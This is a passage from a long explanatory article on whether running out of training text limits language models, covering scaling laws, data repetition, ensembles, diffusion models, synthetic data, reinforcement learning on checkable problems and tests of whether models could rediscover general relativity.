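The largest training datasets with published sizes have not clearly kept up with the trend. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and Meta trained Llama 4 on about 30 trillion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes taking a model trained on roughly 16 trillion tokens and training it further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. If the largest datasets had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion, they would have reached nearly 70 trillion by early 2026. Developers may have found less good text than they wanted, or they may have found better uses for the computing power, but the published figures don't show which.

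Outsiders lack even these figures for many of the most capable models. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4's dataset. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from the estimated computing used to train it and the Chinchilla rule, while Epoch AI lists 4.9 trillion. Epoch AI also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, far more than for any other model in its list. It seems this figure was calculated from the computing used in training, since dividing that amount by six times the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives about 160 trillion. If so, it counts every token the model processed, including any repeats, and gives little indication of how much distinct text there was.

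*What Carries Forward?* (2026) checks 41 language models against 24 indicators of what their developers disclose about pre-training. All 41 are open-weight or open-source, so the audit does not cover closed models. An outsider would need to know a model's size, how much fresh text it had and how many times that text was repeated in training to place it in one of the three regimes.

A rough calculation is still possible. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size would need

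√(20 × 5 × 10²⁶ / 6) ≈ 41 trillion tokens

This is close to the size of Qwen3's dataset and about a seventh of the estimated stock. If the trend continued, a run a year later would use five times as much computing power and need about 91 trillion tokens. That is about a third of the estimated stock of 300 trillion, but the estimate includes an allowance for training on the same text more than once. The indexed web probably has closer to 100 trillion tokens of fresh, usable text, so the run might need most of it.

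On these figures, computing power was still the main limit on the largest known run, and text may be becoming the limit for its successors. The estimate could easily be wrong by a few years, because the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten and developers may spend part of their computing on training that uses no web text. Exhausting the stock would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, making a model ever larger could improve it as much as about a hundredfold increase in computing with enough text to match, after which the gains would level off.

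### What a falling loss does not measure

The data term in the Chinchilla formula covers only a shortage of text from the training source, because researchers usually measure loss on text from the same source. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, for example, used five million documents held out from the collection that supplied its training text. The data term therefore falls to zero as *D* grows without limit, even if every document omits the same fact about the world.

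If nobody has examined the rock ten kilometres beneath a field, people will write the same texts whatever the rock is. A model's loss will therefore be the same whether its guess about the rock is right or wrong.

A topic that rarely appears in the text has almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in a million concerns a rare disease, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. This lowers its average loss by 0.000002. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling the text from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens lowers the average by about 0.007, or 3,500 times as much. The average could fall that far without the model learning anything about the disease.

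Loss still predicts many abilities well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models with the same loss did about equally well on standard tests, whether they had learned from fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. The tests covered trivia, school mathematics, programming and reading, which people write about at length, so they do not show whether a model can work out something missing from its training text.

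A larger collection of text may help with that too, since it can add new subjects and more clues to facts nobody has stated outright, as scattered remarks about towns did for the layout of a map. But Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably have to learn from observations, experiments or other contact with the world eventually to surpass human knowledge of it. To find out whether a model has inferred an unwritten fact, someone has to compare its answer with a measurement that was not in its training data.

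## Can more computing make up for missing data?

A developer who runs short of new text can still use more computing on the text already collected. The options include training on it repeatedly, training larger models or more of them, and having a model rewrite it. In mathematics and programming, a model can also learn from its own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Researchers often express the benefit as data efficiency. A method with a data efficiency of 5 reaches the same loss as an ordinary method trained on five times as much text.

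### What is a repeated token worth?

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much models gain from going through the same text again. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number:

effective tokens = *U* + *U* × 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

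*U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. The constant 15, which they fitted to their results, sets how quickly repeats lose value. The formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent passes through fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Repeating training text a few times is nearly as good as adding new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion new tokens. But by this formula, no amount of repetition can help more than having 16 times as much unique text.

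The formula also implies that rereading never does harm, whereas too many passes can make a model overfit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as fresh but add a penalty. In its simplest form, with *N* for the number of parameters, this is

penalty = *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

*P* measures how readily a training method overfits. Doubling the model's size or the number of repeats doubles the penalty, and doubling the amount of text halves it. In a more detailed version of the formula, which fits better, each repeat does more harm than the last.

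The two formulas divide the same computing budget differently. For one budget and 500 million tokens, Muennighoff's gives a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while Lovelace's gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The larger model did better, scoring 17.7 against 19.3. Muennighoff's group had advised favouring extra passes over extra parameters, partly because they took the basic Chinchilla constants from another group's training runs. When Lovelace's group refitted those constants to Muennighoff's own runs, the disagreement disappeared.

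Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by finding how much fresh text gave the same loss, without relying on a formula. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeats fell to half after four or five passes when total training was 20 tokens per parameter or less, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Going over one portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than repeating the whole collection.

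They also fitted a scaling law with a penalty for overfitting. Given 500 million tokens of data, it predicts that loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for about five passes over the data. Within the range they tested, any further computing spent on enlarging the model or repeating the data makes the model worse. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) also includes an overfitting term and reports that the law fits models of text, images and scientific data.

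Repeating data can be more useful in later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when an already trained model is trained further on long worked solutions, several passes over a small set can work better than one pass over a larger set, even with the same amount of computing.

### Larger models and ensembles

The finding that extra computing makes a model worse depends on how developers train it. Chai and Xiong kept their training settings largely the same throughout. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues on 200 million tokens, larger models kept improving once weight decay was strong enough. The researchers also estimated how much text their methods were worth:

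| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| The same, with unlimited models combined | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite size. Among the models actually trained, the best single model had a data efficiency of 2.09, and a combination of five had 3.75.

A combination of models is called an ensemble. Suppose two models each predict which of two words comes next. At one place in the text, the first gives the right word a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. At another place, the figures are reversed. Each model has an average loss of

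(−ln 0.8 − ln 0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.92

Averaging their predictions gives the right word a probability of 0.5 both times, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The ensemble does better although neither model has improved, because a confident mistake raises the loss more than a confident success lowers it. Models that start from different random parameters tend to learn different patterns from the same text, so averaging partly cancels their mistakes.

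An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing to run as a single model. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra computing by having the ensemble generate text and training one new model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model was the same size as one member of the ensemble but kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, used both methods to explain why extra computing had seemed harmful. With 100 million tokens and fixed settings, their models' loss fell to 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ operations, then rose with more computing. When they adjusted the settings to each model's size and used ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at the same budget and below 3.20 with ten times as much computing. Adjusting the settings without ensembles only delayed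 the rise in loss.

The largest gains come from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which also uses 100 million tokens. It builds an ensemble by saving a copy of a model, making large changes to the model's parameters, letting it settle and saving another copy, rather than training every member from scratch. It also trains each copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. The final ensemble gives the most useful copies more weight.

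After 256 passes through the text, this method had a data efficiency of about 12, compared with about 10 for an ordinary ensemble. After 960 passes, its data efficiency had risen only to about 12.9. These figures use the baseline of a public contest run by Q Labs, the company behind the method, so they are not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues.

### Do diffusion models need less text?

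Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model is trained on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a new exercise every time.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best after 50 passes through the data and the diffusion models after 500. Fitting Muennighoff's formula to the diffusion models gave a constant of about 500 instead of 15. The autoregressive models were better at small computing budgets, but the diffusion models overtook them as computing increased.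 *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small comparison, where the autoregressive model learned faster but overfitted earlier.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same crossover in models trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code. It also reports that adding noise to the training of autoregressive models helps but "cannot close the gap".

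Other researchers suspected that the autoregressive models had simply overfit more easily. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests. An ordinary autoregressive model scored 46.8% and a diffusion model 48.1%. An autoregressive model with some of its input tokens hidden scored 48.0%, so hiding tokens seemed to account for almost all of the diffusion model's advantage. Autoregressive models did even better with other protections against overfitting, scoring 50.0% with stronger weight decay and 51.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

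Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, then applied strong weight decay to both types. These are the losses for models of 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens:

| Type of model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's large lead disappeared. The small remaining difference may not be real, because the method of scoring diffusion models gives only an upper limit on their loss. Xu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gap came largely from training the autoregressive models with too little protection against overfitting. They used far less text than Ni's group, so diffusion could still have an advantage at larger scales.

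Hiding tokens still helped when Xu and colleagues combined it with strong weight decay. Training autoregressive models on both intact and partly hidden passages improved them about as much as using 1.3 times as much text would have.

### Text written by models

A language model can write unlimited text, but training on that text can make later models much worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor only on text its predecessor had written. Over several generations, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28, and the models increasingly produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse. Rare material disappears first, because a model that seldom writes about something produces few examples for its successor to train on.

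A simpler case shows how the errors build up. Suppose somebody measures 100 people whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a model learns the average. It will typically be wrong by 10/√100, or 1 cm. The model then generates 100 heights, a second model learns the average from those alone, and so on. Each generation adds an independent error of about 1 cm. The squares of such errors add up, so after 100 generations the typical error is

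√100 × 1 cm = 10 cm

Now suppose that each generation learns from all the heights so far, including the real ones. The *k*th batch makes up only 1/*k* of the collection, so it shifts the average by only about 1/*k* cm. However many generations follow, the typical error stays below

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.28 cm

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for linear regression, a method of fitting straight lines to data. They found that small language models also stayed stable when the original text remained in the collection. Shumailov's group had seen only slight deterioration when they kept a random tenth of the original articles.

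Keeping the original data therefore prevents runaway collapse, but synthetic data can still do harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that if a fixed share of the training data comes from a flawed model, adding more data in the same proportions can eventually stop helping. In the heights example, the synthetic data never help. The best estimate still comes from the real measurements, with an error of 1 cm, because the first model had already extracted all the information they contained about the average.

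A language model trained on scarce text has usually not learned everything it could from that text, so adding synthetic text can help. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original together. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the first model. That is as low as their estimate for an infinitely large model trained without synthetic text.

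This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The teacher's text contains no information about the world beyond what the teacher learned from the original, but the inequality does not imply that the teacher used all of that information. One explanation, which Kim's group take from earlier theoretical work, is that the student combines the patterns its teacher found with others it finds itself, much like an ensemble of two models.

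Mandal and colleagues discuss another explanation, which applies when a student learns from its teacher's probabilities as well as the words the teacher chooses. If a sentence ends with "sofa", the original text shows only that word. A teacher might also give some probability to "couch" and almost none to "Tuesday", from which the student can learn something about how the words are related. The teacher learned this from other sentences in the same collection.

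Rewriting existing documents is a related method, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested with invented biographies. A model trained on only one version of each biography could answer about 10% of questions about people who were not covered in its question-answering training. With five versions, which put the same facts in different words and orders, it could answer about 97%. The rewritten biographies contained no new facts, but training on them led the model to store the facts in a form it could use. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kim and others in which generating more rewritten versions of web documents further lowered the loss.

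If the rewriting model has read far more than the student, it can also add knowledge from its larger collection of text. This can be very useful to the student's developer, but the student is also learning indirectly from that text, so its improvement does not show how much a learner could get from the small collection alone.

### Problems with checkable answers

Synthetic text is more useful when there is a way to check whether it is right. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If a program can calculate the score, nobody needs to write out a solution.

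*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an influential way to train a model on its own answers. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program checked them by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. For example, if 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Training strengthens each correct answer in proportion to 0.75, its distance above the average, and weakens each wrong one in proportion to 0.25, its distance below. A model trained this way, without worked solutions, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition for American school students.

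The model learns nothing when all its answers are wrong, because none is better than the average. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.006%. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve occasionally. Developers can start with easier problems and move to harder ones as the model improves.

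Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made up for missing data in mathematics by using computing to produce both exercises and evidence of which solutions were correct. It trained on about 80 million problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When a competition problem was too hard, it generated easier variants and trained on those until it could solve the original. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though some took days.

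It is harder to tell how much such training adds to what a model could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models caught up with or overtook them over hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied problems produced solutions the original model did not find even in many attempts.

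Another 2025 experiment, by Yiping Wang and colleagues, raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on one problem. All but about nine points of the gain came from getting the model to present its answers in the expected form. One problem could hardly have taught the mathematics behind those nine points, so the model must have learned most of it from its earlier training text.

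A proof checker lets a model discover what follows from rules people have already written down, as AlphaZero did with chess. Running a program shows what that program does, though a program can pass its tests and still fail on cases the tests omit. Neither method can determine whether a new compound slows a disease. Checking that would require a biological experiment or a trial on patients, and each result would take time and money as well as computing.

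### How much more could a learner get from the same text?

The experiments with fixed collections give some evidence of a limit. Kim and colleagues repeated theirs with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited text. Their three methods approached similar final losses, between 1.89 and 1.96, at similar rates. If this holds at larger scales, the better methods need about a fifth as much text to reach a given loss, but all three reach nearly the same final loss. Finzi and colleagues' automaton experiment shows the limit more directly, since unlimited training could not recover the cells they had hidden.

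Each of these results shows a ceiling for a particular training method, not for data efficiency itself, and researchers have repeatedly found methods with higher ceilings. Human learning suggests that much greater efficiency may be possible. Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble, trained on about as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered, answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, where guessing would score about 25%. A 13-year-old would probably do much better, although with help that the models did not have.

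The known methods may also be too expensive for the largest collections. Mandal's group used a model with 18 parameters for every token and went through the text 960 times. Doing the same with Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take

6 × (18 × 15 × 10¹²) × (15 × 10¹²) × 960 ≈ 2 × 10³¹ operations

This is nearly 50,000 times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would need almost seven years to reach it. A larger collection may not need as many parameters or passes per token, but nobody has tested these methods at anything close to that scale.

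## Can a model trained on past knowledge make the next discovery?

A model could learn everything in a collection of text and still be unable to discover anything that isn't in it. One way to test whether a model has this limit is to train it only on text from before a famous discovery, then see whether it can make the discovery itself.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In earlier remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he wondered whether a system could invent Go, rather than just play it, or find relativity with the information Einstein had.

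The cutoff year affects how much of general relativity a system would have to discover itself. In 1907, Einstein had the idea that became the equivalence principle, and he had published it by 1911. The principle holds that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. A system trained on text up to 1911 would start with this principle, but it would still have to find the mathematics of curved spacetime and the final equations, which took Einstein until November 1915. With a cutoff of 1906, it would have to find the principle too.

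Other researchers have proposed a fuller version of this test. Developers submit their system and its training method before an expert committee chooses a breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The system receives a description of the problem scientists faced, worded so that it doesn't point to the clues that turned out to matter. It can also request experiments, and a team supplies the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

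Hassabis's version of the test, as reported, measures how far a system can reason from a fixed record. Letting the system request experiments would also test whether it can tell which observation to make next. If a system failed with the fixed record but succeeded once it could request experiments, its problem would have been a lack of data.

### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla tried this on a small scale with Machina Mirabilis, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He described landmark experiments to it and asked for explanations. Some answers pointed in the right direction, such as a suggestion that light carries energy in definite amounts, which is the idea behind Einstein's 1905 explanation of how light knocks electrons out of metal.

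Hla had doubts about these partial successes. Modern knowledge might have leaked into the training text, since old books often come with later introductions and library records contain wrong dates. If one token in 100,000 came from such material, the collection would include 220,000 modern tokens, about the length of a textbook. He also worried that his prompts were leading. Whoever writes them knows which of the thousands of experiments done before 1900 turned out to matter, and mentioning those gives away part of the answer. Finally, an AI model judged the answers, and because it was trained on modern physics, it may have credited vague sentences with ideas they didn't contain.

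Two other historical models, Talkie and Ranke-4B, were not built to make discoveries, and their training text ends too late for Hassabis's test. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, by which time general relativity was well known. Its developers did test whether it could pick up an unfamiliar skill, writing simple computer programs, after seeing a few examples. Ranke-4B, whose text ends in 1913, is meant to help historians and social scientists study what people of the time wrote. Its cutoff is slightly too late because Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity that year.

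If any of these models failed to find relativity, the failure would say little about the limits of past knowledge. Far less old text than modern text exists in digital form, so the models are weak at everything. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from model size and data, gives a rough idea of the handicap:

| Model | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data |
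|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 22 billion | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Talkie | 260 billion | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 16 trillion | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A larger model would not make up for the shortage of text. By this formula, an infinitely large model trained on Talkie's text would have a loss of about 1.96, close to the 1.97 of Chinchilla, a 2022 model. The formula probably underestimates the loss of historical models, because it treats scanned books, which contain many misread characters, as equal to modern web text. Training on the same text repeatedly and combining several models could make up for some of the shortage, but Llama 3.1 had about 60 times as much text as Talkie.

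A success would therefore be more informative than a failure, provided that no later knowledge had leaked into the training data. Developers could instead start with modern text and remove discussions of relativity, which would leave plenty to train on. But they would also have to remove text that could reveal the theory indirectly, including material on black holes and satellite navigation and much science fiction.

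### Did general relativity come before its data?

Some researchers think a language model would fail the Einstein test however much text it had. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction is like running a program to see what it outputs. Induction is like writing a program that fits a set of examples. Abduction means proposing an unseen cause, or a new rule, to explain a surprising result. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that led to general relativity.

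He first points out that Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and that the main confirmations of Einstein's theory came after Einstein had published it. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, so it would have had no reason to rebuild the theory of space and time.

The obvious objection is Mercury's orbit, which turned 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicted. Zahavy replies that astronomers kept the law and blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. He is right that the error was tiny on average. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times a century, and each circle is 1,296,000 arcseconds, so 43 arcseconds is less than one part in ten million of its motion. But scientists also compare an error with the uncertainty of the measurements, and this one was large by that standard.

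Still, the anomaly did not reveal its own cause. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Raising the power by a small amount δ makes an orbit turn by δ/2 of a full circle on each revolution, so over a century Mercury's would turn by

415 × 1,296,000 × 0.00000008 ≈ 43 arcseconds

General relativity gives the same result without a number chosen to fit. The turn on each revolution, in radians, is

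6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 a century. A learner that knew only about Mercury might well have chosen Hall's patch, and Zahavy suggests that a system looking for the most compact description would do something similar. More data could have corrected it. By 1903 Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's orbit had ruled the patch out, four years before Einstein began work on gravity.

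Mercury's orbit also played a larger part in Einstein's work than the argument allows. It helped him reject a wrong version of his theory and recognise a better one, though it did not suggest the theory to him. In December 1907 he wrote to a friend that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravity would explain the orbit. According to Zahavy's own history, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that the 1913 draft gave the wrong answer for Mercury. His revised equations gave the right one on 18 November, a week before he presented the final theory.

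The other relevant evidence comes from comparing inertial mass, which is how strongly an object resists acceleration, with gravitational mass, which is how strongly gravity pulls on it. If the two are equal, everything falls at the same rate. Newton confirmed the equality with pendulums to one part in 1,000, and the physicist Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the two masses should be equal, though Zahavy presents these measurements as a success for it.

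Suppose that, after Newton's pendulum tests, one theory requires inertial and gravitational mass to be exactly equal and another allows any difference up to one part in 1,000. The second theory has only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing agreement to one part in a billion. Eötvös's result would multiply the odds in favour of the first by about a million, or 20 bits of evidence, whereas three frames of a falling apple provide almost none. But physicists could add the equality to Newton's theory as an assumption, as they did, and it would then predict the result just as well. The measurements favour Einstein's theory only for a reasoner that counts an unexplained assumption against a theory.

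In a passage that Zahavy quotes, Einstein recalled that the equivalence principle gave "a deep physical meaning" to the "uncommonly peculiar" law that all bodies fall alike. He also recalled learning of Eötvös's experiments only later, so he did not need their nine digits of precision to have the idea. Zahavy is right that no failed prediction forced Einstein to start, but the record already contained evidence for his theory, mostly in the form of an unexplained coincidence.

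### Does the jump require a body?

Zahavy argues that Einstein made the jump by imagining physical sensations. In Einstein's thought experiment, the floor of an accelerating box catches up with all released objects at once, so they appear to fall together as they would on Earth. On this view, an AI system needs a physically consistent simulation that it can act in, because a model trained on text has no sensations to draw on.

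The main support for this is Einstein's statement that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. One person's memory of how he thought is weak evidence about what every possible system must do. The thought experiment can also be stated in a few sentences, and a text-trained model can follow the reasoning in that form.

In the ARC-AGI test, solvers infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Zahavy accepts that these puzzles already require an abductive leap, and leading models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the version he cites. He says the puzzles lack the physical side of Einstein's insight. That may be true, but the claim of structural incapacity then depends on the physical side, which is the hardest part to test.

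Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. He thinks it might even have caught the mistake about static gravitational fields that led Einstein and Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations and delayed them by about two years. A 1911 cutoff supplies the equivalence principle, so Hassabis's test mostly covers work that Zahavy already expects a strong model to manage, and a pass would not refute Zahavy's main claim.

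### New frameworks

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, also hold that Einstein started from principles instead of fitting data. They divide discoveries in physics into three categories:

- Category A: a new solution, prediction or device, such as an accurate weather model.
- Category B: a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws.
- Category C: a new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus or general relativity.

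They list AI discoveries in categories A and B but none in C. They also note that AI's best-known successes have moved away from explicit laws. Early programs searched for equations, while recent systems such as AlphaFold predict very well without providing any.

Shalyt and colleagues think the harder part of discovery is judging which of many new ideas deserves years of work. They do not think AI systems lack creativity, since these systems have found surprising constructions in mathematics. The best physicists seem to have a feel for which ideas are worth pursuing but rarely write down how they choose, so models have little to learn this from. If so, training on more physics papers of the usual kind would help little. Training may also discourage unusual ideas by rewarding answers that look reasonable to most people in a field.

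This explanation is plausible but untested, and the absence of category C discoveries is weaker evidence than it seems because people make them very rarely. If physicists made ten in a century, we would expect only about 0.3 in the roughly three years that language models have been of much use in research. Shalyt and colleagues also consider that the remaining theories may be too complicated or too hard to test for anyone to find. They suggest trying AI systems on artificial worlds with simple hidden laws. If the systems succeeded there and in historical tests but still found nothing comparable in the real world, the obstacle might be physics itself.

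### Reasoning in unfamiliar physics

Tests in artificial worlds also avoid the weaknesses of historical models. They can use a full-strength modern model, and if the laws are invented, no textbook contains the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three models written observations from three artificial worlds. The models could not run experiments, whereas models in *NewtonBench* and similar tests can.

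In the first world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object moves at full speed as soon as somebody pushes it and stops as soon as the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and each substance moves toward its natural place. The models' training text covers this physics but nearly always describes it as wrong. In the third, called Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second.

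The models had to propose rules that explained the observations, restate those rules precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work. Each step took place in a fresh session, with only the model's earlier written answers carried over. In the first two worlds, the models also had to avoid terms such as "inertia" and "gravity", which might bring in familiar physics. A trial passed only if the first three steps were right and, in those two worlds, the rules as a set were compact and well organised.

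Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts in each world. Together they passed 6 of the 15 trials in the first world, 6 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

The first world shows how much these totals depend on the marking. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were redundant or poorly organised. Counting only the physics, the three models passed 9 of 15 trials. Gemini made a more basic error in four of its five trials, where it fell back on the ordinary law.

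In Decay World, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they returned to standard physics. In ordinary physics, the height a thrown ball reaches depends on the square of its speed, so a model using that relation would predict that a 1% loss of speed lowers the height by nearly 2%. In Decay World, both fall by 1%. In every world, the models also failed to report any earlier error of their own in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

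With only 15 trials, passing none is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, assuming the trials are independent. The marking is also strict, since a trial fails if it contains one wrong prediction or uses a forbidden word, even just to say that it doesn't apply.

Strict or faulty grading can make models look much worse than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found this with more conventional problems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 32.3% on 70 challenges from CritPt, a difficult physics test. After experts audited the questions and grading and kept 54 of the challenges, it averaged 87.5%. The paper concludes that leading models are nearly perfect on a broad range of well-defined physics problems.

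The two results are compatible because knowledge of standard physics helps a model solve standard problems but hinders it when the laws are different. How much it would hinder a real discovery depends on how far the new theory departs from the old one in everyday cases. General relativity departs only very slightly from Newton's theory in such cases, and any successor to current physics must likewise agree with current physics wherever experiments have confirmed it. Decay World contradicts familiar physics from the first observation, so in this respect it is harder than a real discovery would be.

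### A limit by definition

Two papers go further and try to derive limits on discovery from the training data. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, say that a task lies beyond a language model's reach if it meets any of three conditions:

- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain.
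- It concerns information from after the training cutoff.

These conditions are part of the definition of the horizon, so the paper assumes the limit instead of deriving it. The assumptions are also doubtful. Text has no natural convex hull, because the hull depends on how one turns words into numbers, and falling slightly outside a hull is often harmless. The third condition is reasonable for facts that nobody could infer from earlier ones, but many later findings follow partly from what people already knew.

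To test the idea, Kimuya and colleagues asked a model they describe as "GPT-5.2 class" to write a program to generate measurements from a short circuit containing diodes. They compared the output with data from a real circuit. In one version the model received only the voltages and currents, and in the other it received the full experimental procedure.

The generated data looked artificial. Real measurements of voltage and current have separate errors, so they never exactly satisfy the equation that links them. The typical mismatch in resistance was about 0.006 ohms in the real data, but about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the data from the first version, as expected from a computer's rounding errors. The program had evidently calculated one quantity from the other. With the full procedure, the model produced only voltages below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range in which the diodes matter.

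This is a useful warning against treating generated numbers as measurements, but it is weak evidence about discovery. Nobody can reproduce the noise of a particular sensor without measuring it, and the comparison did not include a human expert working from the same instructions. Textbooks explain that separate instruments have separate errors, and a programmer could simulate them in a couple of lines of code, so the model made a mistake about something its training data covered well. Kimuya and colleagues also allow that a model connected to a simulator and updated with new experimental results could cross the horizon, though they would no longer call it a pure language model.

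### Facts seen only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) offer a more careful theory in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, using a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notes is then about 12 in 100. If nearly every species had appeared many times, a new one would be unlikely.

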